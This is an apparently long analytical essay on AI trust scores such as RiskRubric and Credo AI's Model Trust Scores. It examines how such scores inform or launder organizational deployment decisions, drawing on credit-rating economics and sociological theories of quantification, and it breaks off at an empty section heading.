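# How quantitative trust scores change organizational deployment decisions and accountability

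## What an AI trust score is and how it enters a deployment decision

An AI trust score is a number or letter grade that its issuer offers as a summary of how safe, reliable or compliant an AI system is. The deployer, the organization that decides whether to use the system, may look up a score before approving a language model for a customer chatbot, or may compute one from its own records. Most trust scores are composite scores: the issuer measures several things separately, weights the results and adds them into one figure. The person who approves or rejects the system sees this figure when making the decision. The figure also stays on record, and people will look for it if the system later does harm.

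The format is older than its use on language models. SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (2025) describes how a company's cybersecurity is scored from 0 to 100 on each of ten factors, which are weighted to reflect relative breach risk. AIwire (2019) reported on a product called Certifai that already produced an "AI Trust Index". The software tested a customer's model without inspecting its internals, by feeding it slightly altered versions of a data set hundreds of thousands of times or more to find the points at which the outputs changed from biased to unbiased.

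Several kinds of organization now issue scores. Vendors, the companies that supply AI systems, publish benchmark results for their own models. Eisenberg (2025) recalls in *Introducing Credo AI Labs* that when most results came from vendors, they typically left out the unfavorable ones. Third-party assessments come from someone other than the vendor or the deployer, regardless of who pays for them. For example, in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the evaluation company Aymara AI gave 20 commercial models mean safety scores between 52.4 and 86.2 percent. Security companies also issue ratings. Lakera's *Risk assessment* rates every AI agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools) from Critical to Low and lists the risks behind each rating. Governance platforms, the software companies use to register and track their AI systems, compute scores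 from the customer's own entries, as in Collibra's *AI trust score*. Among audit firms, Deloitte's Italian firm now issues scores as well.

FICO, the credit-scoring company, also uses the term for a score it attaches to each question and answer while a system runs. This score indicates whether the exchange is within the model's intended subject, and it comes after the decision to deploy.

### RiskRubric

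The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, announced its rating system RiskRubric in August 2025 and opened it to the public that September. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) traces the idea to complaints from security chiefs that engineers were waiting for approvals and risk decisions had become guesswork. According to *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (Cloud Security Alliance and Noma Security, 2025), the security company Noma built the testing engine, Haize Labs contributed methods for attacking models, and Harmonic Security advised on privacy. The service was free and covered more than 150 models at launch.

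The engine tests each model with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts, scans the code and reviews the documentation. The results determine a score from 0 to 100 for each of six pillars. Transparency covers published data sources, training disclosures and license terms. Reliability covers how much the outputs vary when a test is repeated. Security covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, which is text crafted to override a model's instructions. Privacy covers leaks of training data and the model's tendency to request personal details. Safety covers harmful content, and Reputation covers the model's history. A formula combines the six scores into an overall score and a grade from A to F.

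Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reports the first results, from September 2025. Overall scores ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and 54 percent of the models earned an A or a B. Hugging Face, which hosts more than 500,000 models, suggested that teams set a minimum score for procurement or deployment, such as 75. More than half of the scored models would meet that minimum, since it is below the median.

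Sources differ on how often grades are updated. Sima promised a monthly refresh, while Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes daily scoring. Gal Moyal of Noma told ReversingLabs, a software-security company that interviewed practitioners about the tool, that the engine scans each new model version on release and re-evaluates every listed model monthly.

In June 2026 CSA announced a second version of RiskRubric. Catteddu (2026) explains in *RiskRubric Updates* that companies now deploy agents, along with servers that connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so testing the model alone leaves much of the system unmeasured. He also calls a single testing engine a single point of failure. In the new version, Security's weight falls from 25 percent to 20. Reliability and Privacy (previously 20 percent each) and Transparency and Safety (previously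 15 percent each) all move to 16. A new pillar, Excessive Agency, also gets 16 percent and measures whether a system stays within its assigned scope. Catteddu says CSA removed Reputation, previously 5 percent, because it mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behavior. The scoring will also vary somewhat with the type of service. SecurityScorecard ties its weights to breach risk, but Catteddu cites no incident data for the change, so the RiskRubric weights are best read as the designers' opinion about what matters.

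Version 2 also lets several "scanner" operators run the tests, with CSA in charge of the method. The first are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk. An operator must keep its raw test results for audit, declare which version of the method it uses, produce reasonably stable scores on reruns, and disclose when it scores its own or an affiliate's products. Catteddu lists no matching duty for an operator that scores a paying customer. This could apply to Tumeryk. CIO Influence's *Tumeryk Partners with Cloud Security Alliance, Co-Authors Industry AI Risk Framework* reports that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the version 2 concept paper and that the company offers RiskRubric assessments, with "audit-ready documentation", to vendors as well as buyers. Each score also comes with a new confidence index, which rises with the number of distinct scanners that contributed. As Catteddu describes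 it, the index does not depend on whether those scanners agree.

The version 2 platform has probably not launched. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) gave a launch date of the third quarter of 2026. In late November, Catteddu's post still gave that date, and the CSAI Foundation, CSA's AI arm, listed papers from October and November on its page of newest work but no launch. Tumeryk has offered a beta of its own version 2 scanner since June.

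### Credo AI's Model Trust Scores

RiskRubric gives a model the same grade for every deployer. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, built its Model Trust Scores on the premise that a model's fitness depends on the job. *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case* (Shattuck, 2025) introduced the scores in March 2025 as a two-stage procedure. The deployer first rules out every model that fails a fixed requirement on security, compliance or infrastructure, then compares the remaining models on capability, safety, affordability and speed for a particular use case. Because the requirements come first, a model cannot make up for a security failure by being cheap and capable, as it could if everything went into one average.

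Credo AI runs no tests of its own for these scores. It collects benchmark results from outside evaluators, and a language model then judges how relevant each benchmark is to the use case, on a scale from 1 to 5, separately for capability and for safety. Eisenberg gives the formula that turns relevance into weight:

weight = ((relevance − 1) / 4)²

A benchmark with relevance 5 gets a weight of 1, one with relevance 3 gets 0.25, and one with relevance 1 gets 0. If a model scores 0.60 on a benchmark of relevance 5, 0.90 on one of relevance 3 and 0.95 on one of relevance 1, its plain average is 0.82. Its weighted average is (0.60 + 0.25 × 0.90) / 1.25, or 0.66. The score therefore depends heavily on the relevance judgments, which the language model makes from descriptions of the benchmarks.

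Many models have no result on many benchmarks. Credo AI fills these gaps with estimates based on the scores of models that performed similarly elsewhere. Eisenberg defends this by arguing that a missing result used to suggest that the vendor was hiding something, but now mostly means that an outside evaluator has not yet tested the model. Estimating scores this way is plausible for capability tests but less so for safety, since two models can be equally good at mathematics and have had quite different safety training. Credo AI also publishes a confidence score, which falls when much of the result comes from estimates or marginally relevant benchmarks. A deployer who copies only the safety score into an approval form omits this warning.

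Eisenberg presented the scores in September 2025 as the first prototype of an experimental unit where "nothing is guaranteed", and Credo AI's *Where Governance Moves at the Speed of AI* also describes them as the unit's first project. Meanwhile, Credo AI's *See Model Trust Scores for DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7, OpenAI o1* recommends them to enterprises as a way to filter out high-risk AI and fast-track the rest.

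### From a test to an approval

In *RiskRubric*, Reavis (2025) gives the example of a developer who asks to build a new model into a customer chatbot. Before anyone at the company sees a grade, the scanner sends the model prompts that try to override its safeguards and logs the transcripts. From these it derives S1, an indicator of susceptibility to direct prompt injection. Another indicator, SF2, comes from comparing the model's statements with trusted references, and a third, P1, from trying to draw out personal information. The indicators combine into pillar scores, which combine into the composite score.

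Each level of summary drops detail. A grade of B leaves out the sentence in the transcript that made the model fail. The Aymara AI results suggest that the loss can be large. The same 20 models averaged 95.7 percent on misinformation and 24.3 percent on privacy and impersonation, a gap that a single overall score would hide.

Next, someone at the company has to choose a cut-off. No issuer can make that choice for them, because it depends on how much risk the company will accept and for what gain. Practitioners who spoke to ReversingLabs differ on where to set it. John Carberry of the security firm Xcape would require an A in security and privacy for systems that handle sensitive customer data, but thought a B might do for a low-risk internal chatbot. Moyal would allow a C-rated model for lower-risk uses if the team adds controls. One company can therefore reject a C-rated model that another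 approves with conditions. Openlayer, which sells an evaluation platform, recommends setting a minimum score for each dimension, so that a model that is very weak in one dimension fails regardless of its composite score.

At the approval stage in Reavis's example, the security team checks the model against baseline thresholds for reliability and privacy. It also fits safeguards to the model's weak spots, adding more monitoring if transparency is low and stricter checks on user input if injection attacks succeeded. Choosing these safeguards requires the pillar scores, not only the composite, and changes what the company builds.

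The pillars describe the model but provide little information about the chatbot. Modulos' *AI Model Risk vs System Risk* (2026) argues that a model score cannot establish deployment risk. Evidence from cloud security shows how much the surroundings can matter. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that rechecked 9,967 findings rated "high". After examining the environment around each one, the agent changed 75 percent of the ratings, mostly downward. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the flagged component. The share for language models could be quite different, but a mediocre model with no access to customer data may likewise be harmless, while a well-graded one with permission to issue refunds may not be.

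Deployment decisions can also draw on scores from governance platforms. Collibra calculates its score for an AI use case from five factors: documentation, progress through the project's lifecycle, the risk rating that the customer assigned, a link to at least one data set, and the scores of the linked models or agents. A "high" risk rating gets 10 points out of 100 and a missing one gets 0, which Collibra justifies on the grounds that someone at least completed an assessment. With equal weights, a high-risk project with complete documentation, linked data and linked models that average 80 scores 68 at the second of four lifecycle stages and 78 at the last, even if its safety hasn't changed. Collibra markets the score as a quick way to tell whether a system is ready for deployment, yet part of it goes up because people have already moved the system toward deployment. Customers can set the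 lifecycle weight to zero, and probably should when they use the score to decide whether to deploy.

After a company approves a model, the score goes into its records. Sima recommends RiskRubric's report cards as evidence for the risk register, the list of known risks that auditors inspect, and Moyal recommends including the grades in reports to the board. The report cards were available immediately in August 2025, but Sima promised the detailed test logs for "the coming months". A company that approved a model before the logs came out could file the grade but not the logs supporting it.

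Suppose a year later the chatbot gives one customer another customer's address. Investigators find a report card with a B in the file. To learn anything from it, they need the date of the test, the model version, the transcripts behind the privacy indicator, the reason for the cut-off, and the name of whoever decided that a B was enough. The scanner operator may have the transcripts, but the reason and the name are on record only if the company wrote them down. NIST, the US standards agency, advises organizations to reassess their AI metrics regularly, drawing partly on error reports, so after the incident someone should also check whether the privacy score measured the right thing.

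### Accountability, cover and risk laundering

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision and to bear consequences for it. A trust score gives the person who approves a deployment a ready explanation. It may also reduce the consequences they face, because they can point to an outside expert who rated the system well.

Cover is the protection from blame that a decision-maker gains by following a score or recommendation. Some cover is reasonable. If a deployment goes wrong, an approver who read the evidence and set sensible conditions should be treated better than one who did neither. An organization that punished both equally would soon have nobody willing to approve anything. Risk laundering is the use of a score to make a risk look checked and to shift blame for it, without learning anything about the risk. The people who do this have usually already chosen the system and need a document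 to justify the choice.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without the checking one would otherwise do, leads to similar paperwork more innocently. Its effect depends on how much checking people would otherwise do, which varies a great deal. RiskRubric's product lead, Michael Machado, said at the launch that security teams were going from weeks of manual model review to instant results. Arnault Chazareix, an engineering manager at the security company GitGuardian, told ReversingLabs, "Is it better than what most people currently do, which is nothing? Probably." A company that replaces weeks of competent review with a grade may end up knowing less than before, but even a rough grade is a gain if there was no review to replace.

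False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports. For example, Modulos quotes one vendor's model report that gives scores of 7.7 for correctness and 8.4 for hallucinations, although the tests probably can't distinguish 7.7 from 7.6. This does little harm on a dashboard, but it matters when a decision depends on a cut-off. If the minimum is 75, a model scoring 74 fails and one scoring 76 passes, even if a second run of the same tests might reverse the results.

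### Signs that separate informing from laundering

A report card doesn't reveal an approver's motives, but other records can show whether a bad score changed a decision. Refusals are the clearest evidence, though delays, added safeguards and switches to another model also count. If a company has scored 60 systems and approved all 60 without conditions, the scores probably haven't informed anyone's decision. A lack of refusals can also have a good explanation, because developers who know the minimum grade may stop proposing models that fall below it. In that case the effect should appear earlier, in the models that teams considered and dropped. Moyal told ReversingLabs that Fortune 100 companies already use the grades to challenge their developers' choices of model, which would be informing decisions in the full sense. But he named no companies or rejected models, and his own company built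 the engine.

Dates and overrides help show whether a score influenced a deployment decision. A score that arrives after the contract is signed cannot have informed the purchase. If the cut-off drops from 80 to 75 in the week a favored model scores 77, that suggests the organization set the threshold to fit its decision. Overrides are human decisions that go against a score. We would expect them to include refusals of systems that scored well as well as approvals of systems that scored badly, each with a reason. If every override is an approval, the organization is following the score only when it supports what people already wanted.

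An organization can easily ask decision-makers what they learned from the score beyond the number itself. Someone who used it to learn about the system can name its weakest pillar and say what the team did about it. With Credo AI's scores, they would also know how much of the safety figure came from estimates. Logs that show whether anyone opened the test transcripts are even better evidence. The check should be more thorough when the stakes are higher, since a team choosing a model to summarize lunch menus can reasonably rely on the grade alone.

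It is harder to tell whether a named person remains responsible for the outcome, because an organization can fake this with a form. Collibra's documentation check covers whether the system has an owner, but a user group counts as well as a person does. In the high-risk example above, having no owner at all would lower the final score from 78 to 70, which higher marks elsewhere could offset. Naming a person proves little unless they have the authority to refuse, the time to read the evidence, and a record of reasons in their own words that go beyond the grade. Someone without the power to refuse is there to take the blame, and the organization has moved the risk onto a junior colleague instead of an outside rater. The clearest sign comes after a failure, when the person who approved the system explains why or everyone refers to the score instead.

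## Theories of what a score does to a decision

A trust score can lead a manager to approve a system by changing how likely the manager thinks a failure is, or by changing how much a failure would hurt the manager. A small model keeps these two effects apart. Suppose a manager gains a benefit b from deploying an AI system, such as a met deadline or a bonus, and bears a cost c if the system fails. If the chance of failure is p, the manager expects to gain b and lose p × c, so deploying is worthwhile when

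p < b / c

In an invented example, b = 1 and c = 20. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of b to c, so it is 5 percent. From experience with similar projects, the manager puts the chance of failure at 8 percent. The expected loss is 1.6 against a gain of 1, so the manager refuses. We assume for now that the organization has the same benefit and cost as the manager, so the refusal suits both.

### Information

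An outside laboratory now offers a test. It passes 90 percent of sound systems and 40 percent of faulty ones, meaning those that would fail in use. Of 1,000 projects like this one, 920 are sound and 80 are faulty. The test passes 828 of the sound ones and 32 of the faulty ones, so a system that passes has a 3.7 percent chance of being faulty (32 in 860). That is below the cut-off, and the manager can reasonably deploy it. Of the 140 systems that fail the test, 48 are faulty (34 percent), and the manager refuses them all.

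This mediocre test misses 40 percent of the faulty systems, but the company is still better off with it. Without the test, the company would refuse all 1,000 projects and gain nothing. With it, the company deploys 860 systems, gains 860, and loses 32 × 20 = 640 on the ones that fail, for a net gain of 220, or 0.22 per project.

A score informs a decision only if some possible result would change that decision, so the same test would be useless to some other deployers. If the manager had started from a 30 percent chance of failure, a pass would lower it only to 16 percent, which is still too high to deploy. If the manager had started from 0.5 percent, even a failed test would raise it only to 2.9 percent, and the manager would deploy whatever the result.

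To do this arithmetic with a real trust score, a manager needs to know how often sound systems and faulty systems each receive a given grade. Even a carefully calculated grade doesn't provide those rates by itself.

### Rating shopping

Suppose instead that the vendor commissions three such tests, each honestly reported and with independent errors, and shows the manager only the best result. A faulty system fails all three with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, so 78.4 percent of faulty systems pass at least once, as do 99.9 percent of sound ones. Of the 1,000 projects, about 63 faulty and 919 sound ones now come with a pass. The chance of failure after a pass is therefore 6.4 percent, which is too high to justify deployment. Even with two tests it would be too high, at 5.3 percent.

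A manager who knows about the shopping refuses to deploy, and the company does no better than it would have without a test. A manager who doesn't know still believes the figure is 3.7 percent and deploys. The company then loses 0.27 per project on average, so it would have done better to ignore the score.

The extra tests would have been valuable if the vendor had shown all of them. Three passes out of three bring the chance of failure down to 0.8 percent, and a manager who deploys only on that result gains 0.57 per project, more than twice the value of one test. Two passes and one failure, the kind of mixed result that a shopping vendor hides, would put the chance at 9.3 percent, higher than before any testing, because this test rarely fails a sound system.

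Economists have modeled this for credit ratings, where the seller of a bond often pays the agency that rates it. Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model assumes that the agencies report honestly. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarizes their finding that noisier ratings give sellers more opportunity to shop and so to exploit naive buyers. Likewise, in the example above, showing the best of the three tests would change nothing if they always agreed. Shopping works only when raters disagree, so it should be a greater danger for qualities that are hard to measure. It is therefore a concern that RiskRubric's new confidence index ignores disagreement between scanners.

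Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that the rating agency is honest. In their model, an agency examines an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, receives an imperfect private signal and proposes a rating. The seller pays only if it wants that rating published. An agency that gives a bad investment a good rating earns the fee now but damages its reputation if the investment defaults. Some buyers are sophisticated and recognize inflated ratings, while the rest trust any published rating.

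The main result of Bolton and colleagues' model is that two competing rating agencies often serve the market worse than one because the seller can choose between them, even though two ratings could carry more information. When reputation develops over two periods, the single agency does better for every set of parameters. Agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more buyers are trusting and an agency is less likely to get caught. They also inflate ratings more for large or repeat customers, whose future fees are worth more.

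The trusting buyers may be intelligent. Bolton and colleagues suggest pension fund managers as an example, since their pay depends only slightly on how their investments turn out, and note that rules requiring good ratings can also make managers trusting. In the deployment model, a manager with little at stake has a low c. Checking a score takes effort, and someone who loses little from a failure has little reason to check. An organization's gullibility may therefore come from its incentives, in which case training people to read scores critically wouldn't fix it.

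Bolton and colleagues find that making sellers pay before they know the rating removes the agency's motive to inflate it. Sellers can still shop for favorable ratings, so the researchers also recommend compulsory disclosure of every rating a seller commissions. They warn that an agency paid regardless of its rating may put less effort into accuracy, so someone has to oversee its methods.

These results apply better to some AI scores than to others. The model leaves out unsolicited ratings, which are very rare in credit markets. Vendors have much less room to shop when a public leaderboard grades their AI systems unasked, because they cannot withhold a bad grade. The model fits more closely when a vendor commissions a private assessment and sends it to prospective customers.

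### Cover

Now suppose the test passes every system, so a pass gives no information and the chance of failure stays at 8 percent. The company still treats a pass as evidence of diligence, and a manager who has one on file takes only half the blame if the system fails. The manager's loss from a failure therefore falls from 20 to 10, which raises the cut-off from 5 percent to 10 percent. The project now goes ahead because its 8 percent chance of failure is below the cut-off.

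The manager's expected gain is 1 − 0.08 × 10 = 0.2 per project. A failure still causes a total loss of 20, however, so the organization's average result is 1 − 0.08 × 20 = −0.6. Someone other than the manager now bears the other half of the loss, perhaps the manager's employer or its customers.

| Situation | Chance of failure if the score is a pass | Manager's cut-off | Decision | Average result per project for the organization |
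|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 8% (no test) | 5% | Refuse | 0 |
| One test | 3.7% | 5% | Deploy after a pass | +0.22 |
| Three tests, all shown | 0.8% after three passes | 5% | Deploy after three passes | +0.57 |
| Best of three, manager unaware | 6.4% (manager believes 3.7%) | 5% | Deploy after a pass | −0.27 |
| Best of three, manager aware | 6.4% | 5% | Refuse | 0 |
| Best of three, manager aware and covered | 6.4% | 10% | Deploy after a pass | −0.27 |
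| Uninformative pass with cover | 8% | 10% | Deploy | −0.60 |

Cover and shopping reinforce each other. Without cover, a manager has a strong reason to ask the vendor how many tests it commissioned, because the manager would deploy at 3.7 percent but not at 6.4 percent. With cover, both figures are below the cut-off, so the answer would not change the decision. The manager may even prefer not to ask, because an answer on file would weaken the protection.

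Cover is also easy to miss. A manager who gets an honest pass deploys at 3.7 percent whether the cut-off is 5 percent or 10 percent, so approvals that follow good scores look the same whether the score informed the manager or protected them.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) formally models recommendations that change preferences as well as beliefs. A decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky action, like a judge who can jail a defendant or release them, and has some information the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. An unnecessary safe choice brings a loss of c₁, and a risky choice that goes wrong brings a loss of c₂. With no recommendation, the best policy is to take the risk when p, the probability that it goes wrong, is at most c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). The manager's 5 percent cut-off fits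 this formula with c₁ = 1, the benefit forgone, and c₂ = 19, the harm from a failure minus the benefit already received.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty for being wrong after going against the recommendation. Call it d₁ for a needless refusal when the advice was to go ahead, and d₂ for a failure when the advice was to refuse. The cut-off becomes:

- after advice to go ahead: (c₁ + d₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + d₁)
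- after advice to refuse: c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d₂)

In the deployment example, a d₁ of 1 raises the cut-off from 5 percent to 9.5 percent, while lowering it to 2.5 percent requires a d₂ of 20. When a project's benefit is small compared with the harm it could do, mild criticism for blocking a well-scored system can nearly double the risk a manager accepts.

McLaughlin and Spiess expect the penalties to be lopsided in the other direction. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test rarely gets sued, and nobody finds out how well a rejected job applicant would have performed. On this view, a bad score makes people too cautious, while a good score does little more than inform them. That seems right for courts and hospitals. In a company, though, a product team notices at once when security blocks its AI model, and it will complain louder if that model has an A. I expect d₁ to matter more for AI deployment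 than for bail, but this is a guess about office politics that the theoretical model can't settle.

For any given recommendation policy, stronger penalties make people follow the advice more and stop using what they privately know, which leaves the organization worse off. The loss is greatest in uncertain cases, because a manager who is sure of the answer has no error to fear. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none, which could not happen if people responded only to the information in the recommendation.

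McLaughlin and Spiess show that publishing a full score instead of a yes or no does not avoid the problem if people read a recommendation into the number. In one of their examples, each kind of error carries a loss of 1, and the algorithm and the human each hold half of the relevant information. If the penalty for a failure against advice is 2, the human refuses every case that the algorithm scores even slightly above a 50 percent risk, regardless of what they know themselves, so their half of the information goes unused in those cases.

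Their proposed remedy is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a middling score loses a little information, but it lets the human decide without having to go against a recommendation. This would be hard for a general rating service because the scores to withhold are those near the cut-off, and each deployer has a different cut-off. A company could do it internally by sending the approver only the test results, without the grade, when the grade is close to the company's minimum.

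McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the penalties from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommended action becomes a person's reference point, the same mistake hurts more after departing from the recommendation than after following it. A manager could therefore defer too much to a score even without fearing blame from an inquiry.

Penalties for defying a bad score can also do good. McLaughlin and Spiess mostly assume that the human would weigh risks correctly if left alone. Suppose instead that the manager expects to have changed jobs before any failure, and so would lose only 10 from one while the organization would lose 20. The manager's cut-off is then 10 percent when it should be 5 percent. A bad score that doubles the blame for a failure brings the cut-off down to 5 percent. A bad score also helps a junior employee under pressure to approve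 a system by giving them a defensible reason to say no.

### Scores written into rules

A score can also be valuable because a rule refers to it. Suppose a regulator or a large customer lets systems that pass skip a lengthy review, and the exemption is worth 1 to the company. The benefit of deploying a passed system rises from 1 to 2, and the cut-off rises to 10 percent. Cover has the same effect on the decision, but the exemption benefits the whole organization and doesn't require fooling anyone.

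*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, by Opp, Opp and Harris, models what happens when regulators rely on bond ratings. Credit ratings inform investors, but regulators also use them to decide what institutions such as banks and insurers may hold. In the model, rules favoring highly rated securities always increase the volume of those securities, but they can make ratings either more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops collecting information and inflates its ratings, because buyers want high ratings for their legal effect.

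The mixed result on informativeness suggests that using a score in a rule doesn't necessarily make the score uninformative. A modest advantage for well-rated systems might even support better testing. But the risk grows with the size of the reward, so a score should stay more informative when it is one input to a review than when it replaces the review.

So far the example has taken the quality of the test for granted, but somebody chooses it. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which auditors of AI companies decide whether to invest in good methods, which cost more, or to do cheap audits that detect nothing. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to develop safely. If a government pays auditors for each unsafe company they catch, and companies behave well whenever they face a good auditor, then good auditors catch nobody, earn nothing, and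 stop investing in good methods.

Bova et al. recommend paying auditors by default and withholding payment when evidence shows they missed something they should have found. This rewards auditors for deterring unsafe behavior as well as for detecting it. The scheme depends on the government's ability to discover the misses, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to buy from auditors. Paying for stricter audits can also slow companies down needlessly when the risks are low. The model is still a useful warning against judging raters by how many failing grades they give.

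### Why organizations want numbers

The economic models take a score as given and describe how a manager uses it. Historians and sociologists have studied why organizations want numbers, and several of their explanations have little to do with accuracy.

In his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that people adopt strict quantitative rules when others don't trust their judgment. He restates the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) with two American examples, one of which is accounting. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants argued that a company's figures mislead without expert interpretation, and they resisted standard categories. They largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating its rules. Accountants also had reason to withhold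 their opinions, since investors could sue over a favorable one that proved wrong.

The other example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. From 1936, the law required it to find that benefits exceeded costs before building a flood-control project. Railroads and electricity companies, which saw public waterways and dams as unfair competition, attacked its figures before Congress. The Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, also both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. The agencies measured benefits by different methods and got contradictory answers, and the open political fight lasted more than a decade. Officials eventually turned to uniform methods and outside economists to prevent more such fights.

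Porter's account fits the security chiefs whose complaints led to RiskRubric, since a published grade is easier to defend than a hunch. It also suggests that people who rely on a grade to protect themselves give up some of their right to exercise judgment, and may struggle to get it back when they need to refuse a system with a good grade.

Numbers also change what people compare. Espeland and Stevens, two sociologists, drew attention in 1998 to commensuration, which *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) defines as comparing different things by a common metric. A composite trust score does this by putting leaked personal data and unstable answers on one scale. If the new RiskRubric weights feed into a plain weighted average, a 12.5-point rise in Transparency offsets a 10-point fall in Security. A manager who approves systems by composite score accepts that trade without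 noticing, though few security managers would agree to it if a vendor proposed it openly.

Mennicken and Espeland also describe how such figures circulate beyond the people who made them. They cite Jerven's work on African development statistics, where aggregate numbers are often arbitrary and full of errors but look accurate and help determine who gets scarce resources. A trust score can lose its caveats in the same way as it passes from the test report to the board.

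In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of decoupling, the separation of formal procedures from actual practice. They argued that organizations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect them, and that an organization without them looks negligent. The procedures often get in the way of the work, so the organization keeps them on paper, lets employees do the job informally, and avoids inspections that would expose the difference. In one example close to a trust score, companies commission econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because the analyses reassure investors. If a plan fails, managers can point to the analyses to show that they followed prudent procedures.

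Decoupling doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that employees in decoupled organizations often work hard to make things turn out well, and they took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good overall. Decoupling differs from risk laundering in this respect. A company could collect trust scores only because its customers expect them and never look at them. The scores would be useless, but the company might still make sound decisions if it tested its systems competently by other means.

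Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, extends this idea to auditing. He traces the spread of audits to political demands for accountability and argues that these demands exceed what audits can do. Audits comfort people who cannot check an organization themselves, but how much assurance they provide is unclear. Audits also change organizations, because employees begin to arrange their work so that an auditor can verify it. Collibra's score is a small example, because a team can raise it by filling in fields without improving the system.

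Critics of Power have said that his thesis is hard to test. The word "audit" now covers practices as different as checking a bank's accounts and reviewing pupils' packed lunches, and each new use seems to support the thesis even though no one has shown that the practices have much in common. The criticism is fair, because if strict and lax assessments both count as rituals of comfort, no observation could count against the theory. Power revisits the argument in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), which its abstract calls "a personal and self-critical account" of how the thesis came about. The book's claims are more useful taken one at a time, and the claim that assessment changes how employees spend their time can be tested.

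One reply to this whole tradition is that numbers can be used to restrain the powerful. Mennicken and Espeland cite Cicero, who in 70 BC used figures to accuse the Roman official Verres of making indecent profits from tax collection. They also review research on "statactivism", activists' use of statistics to challenge official claims about matters such as policing and price inflation. Porter's own evidence supports this reply. Railroads and electricity companies won few of their disputes with the Corps of Engineers, but they could attack the required calculations, and the Corps found it much harder to defend its discretion afterwards.

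The same could happen inside a company. If an executive wants to buy a model from a friend's firm, and it scores 55 while a competitor's scores 85, a junior analyst has grounds to object. Without scores, the executive's opinion would probably prevail. But people can contest a number only if they know how it was made. The opponents of the Corps could question its sampling methods and its assumptions about interest rates. An analyst who sees only a letter grade can ask why the company ignored it, but can't show that it was wrong. Publishing the tests is therefore more important than choosing between a number and a verbal report.

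### What the theories predict

If scores work by informing people, managers should give less weight to a score once they learn that it predicts failures poorly, and organizations that adopt an accurate score should see fewer failures among the systems they deploy. An experimenter could test this by assigning systems random scores and telling participants that the scores are random. If the scores still changed decisions, information could not be the whole explanation.

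The shopping models predict that the scores vendors choose to publish will be higher than those independent raters give the same systems. The gap should be wider where raters disagree more, and it should shrink when vendors must disclose every result. If published and unpublished scores had the same average, vendors would not be shopping much. Mortgage securities before 2008 provide the best-known test. The regulatory model predicts more high grades after a rule begins to reward them. Under that model, accuracy could also fall, but it doesn't have to.

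To test for cover, a researcher has to hold the information fixed and change only the protection from blame. One way is to compare cases with nearly the same risk score that fall on either side of the threshold for an official recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's study of bail decisions, which uses a similar approach to isolate the effect of a recommendation. If decisions don't change at the threshold, any cover the recommendation gives doesn't affect them. If they do change, fear of blame is a likely cause, but so is loss aversion. Researchers can distinguish the two by studying decisions that nobody will review, where fear of blame should disappear but loss aversion should remain.

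Porter's theory predicts that scores spread first among people whose authority is weak or under attack. Finding that secure and trusted experts adopted them just as eagerly would count against the theory. Decoupling should be most common where outsiders expect a score and cannot easily judge the results, and in those organizations introducing scores should not change the pattern of approvals. An unchanged pattern could also mean that the score agreed with what managers already knew, so researchers would need to check whether anyone read the reports. They could readily adapt an experiment Meyer and Rowan suggested, in which banks are shown the same business plan with and without econometric projections to see whether the projections alone bring in larger loans.

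If Power is right, documentation should grow after assessments begin, without a matching fall in failures. A clear fall in failures would be evidence against the view that assessments mainly provide comfort. The result may depend on who pays the assessor and whether anyone checks the assessor's work. Researchers have tested both factors by varying them at random among real auditors.

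## Experiments on how people respond to scores and automated advice

In an experiment, a researcher can give two groups the same case and change only one thing, such as whether the advice is correct, whether a risk appears as a number or a word, or whether a decision-maker followed a recommendation. Researchers can therefore study the information that advice provides separately from the cover it gives decision-makers, which a company's own records rarely allow. Most of the experiments come from medicine, criminal justice and national security, where the advice concerns a patient, a defendant or a military target. Applying the results to a manager who reads a trust score requires further inference, which is safer for some results than for others.

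### Following wrong advice

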